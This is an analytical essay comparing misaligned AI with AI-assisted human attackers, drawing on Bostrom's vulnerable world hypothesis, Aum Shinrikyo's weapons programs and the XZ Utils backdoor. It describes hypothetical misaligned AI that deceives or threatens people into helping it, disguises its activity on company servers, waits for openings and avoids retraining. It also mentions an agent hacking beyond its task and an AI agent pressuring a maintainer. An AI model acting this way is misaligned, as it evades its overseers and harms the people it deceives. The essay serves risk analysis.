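# Misaligned AI and AI-assisted human attackers compared: competence, patience, secrecy and numbers

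## Two kinds of rogue, and why offense-dominant technology matters

Research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two kinds of attacker. One is a person or group who uses AI systems as tools to do harm on a large scale. The other is an AI system that pursues aims nobody meant it to have. Both become more dangerous when technology makes harm easier to cause than to prevent. If the technology is destructive enough, a single successful attack could be a catastrophe for everyone. This raises the question of which attacker people should fear more.

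The answer affects where protective effort should go. A company can vet its customers and block dangerous requests, but those measures don't stop a model that acts without a request. Training a model to do faithfully what its user wants doesn't protect against a user who wants to kill people.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), begins with a doomsday cultist who asks a superhuman AI system to design a pandemic virus and help release it. If the system arrived at the same plan on its own, the virus and the victims would be the same. Nielsen thinks the destructive power matters more than who wields it. But the attacker still has to carry out the plan, and the two kinds of attacker may differ in how often they make mistakes, how long they can wait, how well they hide and how many of them there are.

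### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known statement of the worry about lone attackers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck.

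Bostrom's main example is an alternate history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the idea. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method on their own. Once the method was known, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

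The general hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
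- No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as human motives do. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

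Bostrom describes several ways a technology can be ruinous, such as by rewarding whichever state strikes first. The one most relevant to lone attackers is the "Type-1 vulnerability", a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to qualify. Suppose that a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization to fall within a few years. Easily made bombs that can each destroy a city fall between these cases, because devastating civilization with them would take hundreds of separate attackers, though they need not know of one another. The claim that "one rogue is enough" therefore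 holds only at the extreme end of the range, and elsewhere the number of attackers matters a good deal.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that many people in technology say guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of these. He also worries about basing policy on very unlikely cases with extreme outcomes. The missing data weaken the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but they are less of a problem for the hypothesis itself, since a technology that destroys civilization by default (Bostrom's "black ball") could be invented with no trend leading up to it.

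### What offense dominance means

Scholars of international security call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance, and they usually measure it as a ratio of costs. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example in which a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defense, which gives the defender a three-to-one advantage. If $1 million of attack could defeat $3 million of defense, the attacker would have the advantage. A technology is offense-dominant when causing harm costs much less than preventing it.

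Garfinkel and Dafoe give the ratio a general form. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success S*, the measure is

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

or in words, the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves S*. A higher value means an easier attack. It is one third when the attacker needs $3 million against $1 million, and three when the numbers are reversed.

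Because S* is part of the formula, the balance depends on what the attacker is trying to do. A tool may make it easy to shut down a hospital's computers for a day but leave it very hard to kill a million people. The balance can also change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border protects much less than half as well as a complete wall, because attackers can go around it. Germany did this when it invaded France in 1940 across the Belgian frontier, which the fortifications of the Maginot Line did not cover. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, once the defender can cover the gaps.

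Calling a whole field offense-dominant is therefore risky. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance even for cyber conflict, and suggests asking instead which way AI shifts it. The case for pessimism is stronger in biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a pathogen keeps replicating while researchers look for a cure, and that many viruses still have none. It adds that defenders have to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and the report lists how to steer the balance as an open question. Steering it is hard partly because the same tool often helps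 both sides. Software that finds security flaws, for example, is useful to both defenders and intruders.

### Why a peaceful majority is weak comfort

Almost everyone would refuse to use a weapon of mass destruction. With ordinary weapons, a peaceful majority does much to keep people safe, because a few murderers can do only limited damage. Offense-dominant technology lets a few attackers do damage out of proportion to their number, so how the majority behaves matters less than whether anyone is willing to attack.

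Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 people. The danger depends on how many of them can get hold of the weapon and use it. If n people have access and a share p of people would use it, the chance that at least one of those with access would use it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p stays at one in a million and people with access are as likely as anyone else to use the weapon, spreading access from 10,000 specialists to a million people raises the chance from about 1 percent to 63 percent. With five million people, it is over 99 percent.

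Threatening punishment and reducing the number of potential attackers both work badly in such a world. Punishment does not deter someone who accepts his own death, even if the police catch every perpetrator. Bostrom suggests that halving the group might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be. One person's use of it might kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, with each power of ten about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore also uncertain over about four powers of ten. Halving the group reduces its size by 0.3 of a power of ten, so it prevents devastation in roughly 0.3/4 of cases, or 7.5 percent.

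Nielsen accepts the case for keeping tabs on the few people who want to blow up the world, but argues that a great many people want power over others, and that competition among them could drive dangerous capabilities forward even if nobody wanted an apocalypse. It is more reassuring that people with apocalyptic aims have mostly been bad at achieving them. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with scientifically trained members and a stock of nerve agent, fell far short of what its leaders wanted. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with AI help than without it.

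### The two rogues, and the cases between them

A rogue, human or AI, is an actor that tries to cause large-scale harm or seize power against the will of the rest of society. An AI-assisted attacker is a person or group that chooses the aim of an attack and uses AI systems as tools for it. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

The two kinds of rogue differ in where the harmful aim comes from, however much of the work the AI does. If someone orders an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer and the internet) to wreck a power grid, that person is an AI-assisted attacker even if the agent does everything else. The model's developers would object, but its user intended the attack. A disobedient agent is not always a rogue either. It may break into a system it has no permission to enter because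 that is the quickest way to finish a harmless task. Such an episode is good evidence of what AI systems can do without authorization, but much weaker evidence of what a system with hostile aims would do.

Some cases fall between the two, because an AI system may need people's help. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, describes a scenario in which AI systems win human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and get them to rent servers and acquire property for the AIs. This is still misaligned AI, because the aim is the AI's, but it has taken on some human weaknesses, since a recruit may panic, boast or go to the police.

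In the opposite mixture, a human attacker hands research, intrusion and logistics to AI agents that turn out to have aims of their own. Cold Takes raises the possibility that the AI systems society relies on for help could coordinate with hostile ones. A criminal or terrorist would face the same risk, and would probably be less able to notice it than a large company. The attack may begin by serving the person's aims and end by serving the AI's, in which case neither "misaligned AI" nor "AI-assisted human attacker" describes all of it.

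### Competence, patience, secrecy and numbers

The usual picture is that human attackers make mistakes, rush, leak secrets and are few in number, while a misaligned AI could run as a great many copies and plan over long periods. This picture is based mostly on argument and very little on observation, so each part needs to be tested against what both kinds of attacker have done.

Competence is the chance of carrying out each step of a plan correctly. It matters so much because these chances multiply across steps. If a plan has 20 steps and any error ruins it, someone who gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 1 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, the success rate is 36 percent, and at 99 percent it is 82 percent. A modest improvement on each step could thus turn an amateur with little chance of success into a serious threat, although real attackers can sometimes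 notice and repair their mistakes. An AI's competence may also be uneven, so a system that writes excellent code can still fail at a step that requires physical work or persuading a suspicious supplier.

Patience is the willingness to delay acting until success is more likely. The AI systems in Cold Takes' scenario mostly behave well while they wait for an opening, much as a population on the edge of revolt avoids isolated, doomed attacks. People supposedly find waiting harder because they lose their nerve or their tempers, and they age. Waiting could be risky for an AI too, if its developers are likely to retrain or replace it before the opening comes.

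Persistence, or continuing to try after failures, is easy to confuse with patience, or waiting for better conditions. An attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt reaches even odds of success after 69 independent attempts. A patient attacker might reach the same odds in a single attempt by waiting until conditions are good enough. The persistent attacker has to get through its failures, any of which may bring the police or lead to a software patch. An agent that tries a locked door a thousand times in one night is persistent, but this isn't evidence that it would wait a year for a better chance.

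Secrecy means hiding a plan and its preparation from those who would stop it. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, people fail at this in many ways. Careless or disgruntled employees reveal information, and experts share what they know to impress their colleagues. The usual claim about AI is that a system could falsify the signs of its own activity. Cold Takes describes AI systems that appear to be making money for a company while they use its servers as a headquarters. But the owner of those servers can record what runs on them far more completely than any police force can record a conspirator's life.

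Numbers here means how many attackers, or copies of one attacker, can work at once. Cold Takes estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could run several hundred million instances, or copies, of it for about a year, which is far more than the membership of any human conspiracy. Bostrom's argument about the residual works because people differ, so among enough of them somebody will have the murderous motive. Instances of one model instead share the same weights, the learned numbers that govern its behavior, so a bad aim is likely to be present in many of them or in hardly any. They may also share a blind spot and fail together, which engineers call correlated failure. A large force of people or instances is also harder to hide, since any member can give the rest away.

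## Aum Shinrikyo: money and scientists, but repeated failure

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. It had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, and its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders wanted. The cult had no AI, so its record gives some idea of how competent well-resourced human attackers can be without it.

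Much of what researchers know about the weapons programs comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed former cult leaders, many under sentence of death. For a second edition, *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the team held more interviews and revised its view of how much the cult had produced. The evidence is weakest on the biological program, because the man who ran it would not talk to them. Prison rules also limited each interview to an hour and banned recordings, and the prisoners were recalling events from about 20 years before.

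### From yoga school to weapons programs

The cult's founder was Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. In 1987 he took the name Shoko Asahara and renamed his group Aum Shinrikyo. It had about 1,300 members that year and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. (Bleek worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so his account isn't an independent check on it.) The cult claimed about 40,000 members worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.

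Aum required its members to sign over their estates, and it also ran electronics businesses and restaurants. *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (Sopko and Edelman, 1995), a staff statement for a US Senate subcommittee, put the group's assets at more than $1 billion. Few terrorist groups have had nearly that much money. Bleek writes that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

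The cult also recruited at universities. Danzig and his co-authors describe six men who formed the core of its scientific leadership:

- Hideo Murai had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel.
- Fumihiro Joyu had a master's degree in telecommunications and had spent a month at Japan's space agency.
- Kiyohide Hayakawa had studied agricultural engineering and worked in construction.
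- Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had been a graduate student at Kyoto University's virus research center.
- Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor.
- Masami Tsuchiya, who worked on the chemical weapons, had a master's degree in chemistry.

The leaders were killing people before they had any unconventional weapons. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a training exercise, and the leaders secretly burned his body to protect the cult's reputation. When a friend of the dead man decided to leave, they strangled him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, together with his wife and their one-year-old son. Each crime made it harder for anyone involved to leave, and Danzig and colleagues think the crimes bound the inner circle together.

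Asahara had long predicted the end of the world, and by 1989 he had decided to hasten it. He first tried to win power legally. In February 1990 the cult ran 25 candidates for parliament and spent about $7 million on the campaign. Asahara got 1,783 votes out of about 500,000, and none of the candidates won a seat. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving and ordered four of his senior followers to obtain a biological agent.

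### Five years of attacks

Within months, the cult carried out its first attacks, releasing its material near two US naval bases, an airport, the parliament building and other targets. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice the attacks.

In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. But the cult's leaders expected a raid, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. In 1992 they started again with a different biological agent. They released it in 1993, failed, went back to the first agent and failed again. During one of these attempts, neighbors complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

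The chemical program ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. The two attacks killed 20 in total, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). According to Danzig and his co-authors, before the subway attack the cult had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against 11.

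Aum was persistent rather than patient. It attacked with weapons that didn't work and then tried again, which it could do mainly because nobody stopped it after the early failures.

### Why the attacks failed

Aum's biological program lacked tacit knowledge, which a person learns by doing a job and cannot fully write down, such as a feel for when something is going wrong. Endo had trained on viruses, but his program needed someone experienced with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study. He thought chemistry was different because a person with suitable training could follow written instructions.

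Aum's chemical and biological programs had the same leader, the same sources of money and the same police force to worry about, yet only the chemical program killed people. Bad leadership and fear of the police therefore can't be the whole reason the biological program failed so completely. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the cult could also buy what it needed for chemical weapons more easily, according to Global Security Newswire.

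The cult tested its first biological agent poorly and had little reason to think it worked. Nakagawa tested the material on mice and found no toxic effect, but some of the mice died anyway, and he thought this left some doubt. A member also fell into a tank of the material and nearly drowned, but didn't get ill. The cult attacked regardless. Afterwards its leaders blamed the agent, the equipment and the wind. Because they hadn't first checked that each part worked, they had no good way to tell which had failed. Danzig and colleagues list five possible causes for the failure of the agent alone and can't say which were responsible.

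Testing is hard for any group in hiding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that extensive experiments give intelligence agencies more chances to notice a group. Aum tested badly even though it had remote sites, so fear of discovery explains only part of its carelessness.

Asahara promoted people for religious devotion and gave the highest titles to those who endured the harshest training. Danzig and his colleagues found that this hierarchy made the weapons programs easy to launch and fund, but put them under people who were badly placed to judge technical questions. These managers exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, which left him little chance of learning what was going wrong.

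Aum's leaders isolated people who disagreed with Asahara, and killed some of them. When Nakagawa became depressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month while recordings of his sermons played day and night. Nakagawa later said that this had built up his trust in Asahara. Someone treated this way would be unlikely to tell Asahara that a weapon wasn't ready.

Asahara's prophecies also set the cult's timetable. Around the time of the 1990 attacks, he told followers to join a three-day seminar on a remote island to escape a coming disaster, which committed the cult to a date whether or not its weapon worked. The attacks failed, but about 1,000 people came to the seminar and many of them decided to become monks or nuns. Because the cult grew anyway, the failure did Asahara little harm. He was also easily distracted, and the cult looked into earthquake machines,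 plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium.

**Secrecy kept out expert help.** Aum had thousands of members, but roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for, so they couldn't point out mistakes. The leaders also avoided outside suppliers who might have led the police to them, and made things that they could have bought more efficiently. Danzig and colleagues write that other groups are likely to face the same dilemma, because a small circle keeps a secret well but can draw only on its own members' skills.

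After the arrests of 1990, the cult didn't resume serious work on biological weapons until 1992. Danzig's team calls the Japanese police "remarkably lax", but finds that even occasional or merely expected investigations greatly disrupted the programs. The subway attack was partly an attempt to disrupt an investigation that was closing in on the cult, so the leaders based its timing much more on what they thought the police would do next than on whether they were ready.

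### Control against secrecy

Aum's difficulties partly fit a general account of how violent groups work. *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) uses agency theory, which economists developed to study cases where one person relies on another who has different aims and can't be watched all the time. An ordinary company manages this problem with contracts, audits and the courts, but a terrorist leader who faces it can't go to court.

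In an article summarized by Boing Boing (2013), Shapiro argues that terrorist leaders have to trade off control over their members against secrecy. People willing to join a terrorist group are often passionate and undisciplined, and if left alone they may attack the wrong targets or waste the group's money. Leaders therefore keep detailed records of who is being paid, what people are planning and how they spend the money. But if the police capture a leader who holds these records, they can often use them to take apart the whole organization. A leader who keeps no records is harder to trace, but gets chaotic attacks and out-of-control spending.

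Asahara partly got around this by relying on people so devoted to him that they needed less supervision, and by making them watch one another. One member testified that Asahara always used several people for a crime, so that no one felt free to back out in front of the rest. Shared guilt also partly replaced the paperwork that other organizations use to control their members. A few days after the Sakamoto murders, an aide read the killers the section of the criminal code showing that they could face the death penalty.

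This method also had drawbacks. One of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, ran off with $1.5 million and later demanded part of it for his silence. More importantly, a leader who can trust only devotees is limited to the skills they happen to have. Asahara kept a good deal of both secrecy and control by giving up competence, whereas Shapiro's leaders give up some secrecy to keep control.

The dilemma exists because a group's members want different things. If many instances of one AI model shared an aim, they would have less need to supervise one another. They would still have to exchange messages to divide up the work, which could leave traces. Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee that instances will agree, since they may be working from different instructions and information.

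### How much one failure can prove

Aum is a single, unusual case. Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state group to make and release airborne biological weapons, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, notes that people who doubt the threat cite Aum's difficulties, while others cite the case as a warning.

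If a rich group with several scientists couldn't make a working biological weapon, a lone amateur would probably have done worse. Aum's failure is good evidence of what was possible in the early 1990s with the knowledge the group had. It is weaker evidence about a group with a competent microbiologist and a leader who listened to advice, because several of Aum's worst problems came from Asahara rather than the science.

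Other facts make the case less reassuring. The programs lasted for years after the cult's first murders, and the police failed to stop them despite several opportunities. At the Sakamoto home, for instance, the killers left behind an Aum badge. The chemical program was also more successful than the biological one, and Danzig and colleagues conclude that it had gone further than the subway attack revealed. In their second edition they withdrew an earlier finding that the cult had produced some sarin in its factory, but they still found that it had made substantial amounts in the laboratory. Nakagawa told them that mass production was only a few years away. He was a doctor, not a chemist, and nobody can check his guess, but he knew the program from the inside.

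Danzig compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because many cults have bizarre ideas that come to nothing, and then one turns out to be able to kill (CNAS 2011). On this view, Aum's early failures were a warning, because the group learned from some of them while the police did little. Nielsen calls both the chemical and the biological efforts "especially successful", but that is reasonable only for the chemical program.

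### What better advice could have changed

Whether Aum would have succeeded with a knowledgeable and willing adviser, such as a future AI system without safeguards, depends on how many of the cult's problems the adviser could have solved. Bleek thinks the biological program had more than enough reasons to fail, so that even if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would have remained.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has four stages and a group has a 20 percent chance of getting through each. Its overall chance of success is about 0.16 percent. If advice raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent, the overall chance is still only about 0.7 percent. If advice raises all four to 90 percent, the overall chance is about 66 percent. Advice on a single technical problem would therefore have done little for Aum's biological program, but an adviser who could help at every stage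 might have changed the result.

Several of these failures look avoidable with good advice. An AI adviser could have told the leaders that Endo had the wrong training, that their tests were inconclusive and that attacking on schedule would waste the effort. It could also have made it easier to get expertise while keeping the plot secret. Aum kept out experts because any of them might have gone to the police, but a group can consult an AI system without recruiting another person. If a company runs the system, its staff may notice the requests and block them. They can't do this if the group downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, and CSIS warns that safeguards on such models are often weak.

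Advice would have helped less with hands-on skill. A person can read a correct explanation and still do the work badly, although an adviser who answers questions as problems come up should be more useful than a manual. CSIS reports that advanced models increasingly beat trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but it still counts tacit knowledge among the major constraints on terrorist groups. A 2025 laboratory trial measured how much AI help improves novices' practical performance.

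Other failures had little to do with missing information. Asahara's managers were already withholding bad news, and an AI system would have given them more of it. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and it expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. AI advice also couldn't have removed the physical signs of the work, such as the building sites and the smell. It wouldn't have stopped the leaders from panicking when the police arrested some of them, though it might have helped them judge how much the police knew.

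According to Bleek, Asahara eventually decided from his biological failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end. The explanation was paranoid, but he was right that biological weapons were not working for him. A good adviser could have told him so in 1990, before the cult spent years on them. That advice could have made Aum more dangerous without fixing its biology program, by getting it to put its money and its chemist to work on sarin sooner.

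## The XZ Utils backdoor: a patient human attacker with few visible helpers

An attacker using the name "Jia Tan" was much more patient than Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked before its weapons worked. Tan spent over two years becoming a trusted member of XZ Utils, a project that makes tools for compressing files. Tan then added a backdoor, a hidden way into users' computers that gets around their normal checks. Andres Freund, an engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins to a test machine had become about half a second slower.

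XZ Utils is open-source software, so anyone can read the code and suggest changes, and a maintainer decides which changes to accept. For most of the project's life, the only maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer. Yet nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system, relied on XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

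### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from public emails and code records. Tan first sent the project a small change on October 29, 2021. More followed, and they still look harmless. Collin began accepting them in February 2022.

That April, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Tan's changes were taking too long. Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related project, and Collin apologized for being slow and said that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that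 Collin hand the project to someone else. By June 29, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses in the pressure campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's records and found other accounts that behaved suspiciously, but no direct links between them. The evidence that one attacker controlled all these identities is therefore circumstantial, though it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for the whole pattern.

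By the end of 2022 Tan could add code without asking Collin, and in March 2023 Tan released a version of XZ Utils for the first time. In June someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Przymus and Durieux say it's still unclear whether this contribution was genuine. But Jansen has no other known presence online, and came back in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the version with the backdoor.

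Tan released the first version containing the backdoor on February 24, 2024, and tried to get Linux distributors to adopt it. Tan emailed a developer at Fedora, another version of Linux, and on March 28 asked Ubuntu to take the update. Freund privately reported the backdoor the same day.

### How Freund found it

Freund, who worked on database software at Microsoft, had been seeing odd symptoms for several weeks. Logins were using a lot of processor time, and a tool for finding memory errors was producing warnings. Freund (2024) reported in his public notice, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ Utils and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then traced the problem to the original project. He added that he was not a security researcher.

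Debian withdrew the new version on March 28. It had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They call the discovery lucky, and luck certainly helped, but there were signs of trouble besides Freund's slow logins. Users of Red Hat's versions of Linux had started seeing errors on March 4, and Tan had responded with a false explanation and an updated backdoor. Someone else might eventually have followed up another symptom, but possibly not before the backdoor had reached many servers.

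### What the patience cost

The campaign lasted 29 months from Tan's first change to Freund's report, which shows that human attackers can wait. Tan had direct access to the code for nearly 14 months before releasing the backdoor. There is no sign that Tan tried earlier attacks on the project and failed, so the campaign shows a willingness to wait rather than to keep retrying. Przymus and Durieux think Tan timed the release to get the backdoor into upcoming versions of Red Hat's Linux and Debian.

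Even so, Tan may have had to hurry at the end. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed a change to another part of Linux that would apparently have defeated the attack. The developer had mentioned the plan in late January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this pushed Tan to act sooner. If he's right, waiting had given Tan the access the attack needed, but it had also given other people time to change software the attack relied on. A patient attacker may lose an opportunity this way even if nobody suspects an attack.

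To keep Collin's trust, Tan had to do much of a real maintainer's job for over a year. In Openwall's *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), Alejandro Colomar counted 690 commits (saved changes to the code) under Tan's name. Przymus and Durieux found that only eight commits were malicious, or slightly more than 1 percent. Most of Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations. Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and announced new versions.

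One person probably couldn't do this for many projects at once. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects, but XZ Utils is the only one where investigators are known to have found a backdoor of Tan's. Other successful campaigns might still be secret, so the known cases may make such attacks look rarer and less effective than they are. Even an attacker with little manpower can do widespread harm if many systems depend on the same small piece of software, and the XZ Utils backdoor alone was enough to threaten a large part of the world's servers.

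Tan seems to have automated some of the work, using a grammar checker to find small errors to fix and automatic translation for languages Tan probably didn't know. Przymus and Durieux expect large language models to automate more of it at a lower cost to the attacker. Some of the social pressure could be automated too, since an AI agent has already pressured an open-source maintainer in an unrelated case. If AI did most of the routine work, one person could wait inside many projects at once.

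### Who was behind the name

The operator behind the name Jia Tan has not been publicly identified, and Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that they may never be. The Intercept (2024) called the operation sophisticated and meticulous. Those qualities have led to suspicion that a government was responsible, but skill and patience don't prove it.

Colomar found that 676 of Tan's commits carried the time zone used in China and several other countries, while 14 carried time zones used in eastern Europe and elsewhere. These settings are not good evidence of Tan's location because, as a reply on Openwall pointed out, anyone can fake a time zone. The 14 could still be slips that reveal where Tan was. Freund also considered whether someone had hijacked a real developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several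 mailing lists.

It is also unclear how many people took part. Duo, a security company, notes that Tan may have been one person or an entire team. Nobody involved has publicly confessed, but a small team could easily have kept quiet for this long, so we can infer little from the silence about how many people there were.

The fake identities made it look as if several unconnected users wanted Collin to give up control. To create that impression with real people, an attacker would have had to recruit them, and any of them might have revealed the plan or asked for more money. But the fake identities couldn't share the work, so if Tan was one person with five names, the campaign had only one person's working hours. By contrast, copies of an AI model could each do work of their own.

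### How quickly secrets leak

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how much each extra member endangers a secret. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon be exposed.

In his model, everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in a year, and one leak is enough to expose the conspiracy. If N people know, the yearly rate of exposure is

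φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the conspiracy has been exposed by year t is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

When the number of people stays the same, this simplifies to L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt).

The integral comes from a correction. The original paper multiplied the current leak rate by the time elapsed, which assumes that the group had always been its present size, even if it had been shrinking. For 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40, it gave a 38 percent chance of exposure after 29 years, which then fell as more of them died. It should never fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Critics attacked the equations in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) within days of publication. That March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one in which the chance of exposure never falls. The results for groups of constant size stayed the same, and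 Grimes used the corrected formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

The formula still behaves oddly for huge groups because the rate φ can never exceed 1 a year. Even if a billion people know the secret, the chance of exposure takes about three years to reach 95 percent. Grimes calculates that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would reach that level in 3.68 years. If the rate instead grew in proportion to the number of people, it would take about 1.8 years. The difference is negligible for a group of a few hundred.

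Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders at large American institutions exposed:

| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

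He used the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators. For a group of 100 people, it gives about a 0.04 percent chance of a leak each year, or 0.4 percent over a decade. At the same rate per person, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. The FBI figure is about 60 times higher, which would give a group of 100 about a 2.4 percent chance of a leak each year.

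In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that these estimates are unreliable because Grimes studied only conspiracies that came to light. Nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so p could be too high. But Grimes also counted the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation would give a p 100 times higher. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

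Hagen also reports the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's objection that the whistleblowers in the three cases had not been conspirators themselves. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed misconduct he had taken no part in. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. These cases therefore don't measure how often conspirators betray one another. Hagen adds that a leak may expose nothing, because people may not believe it.

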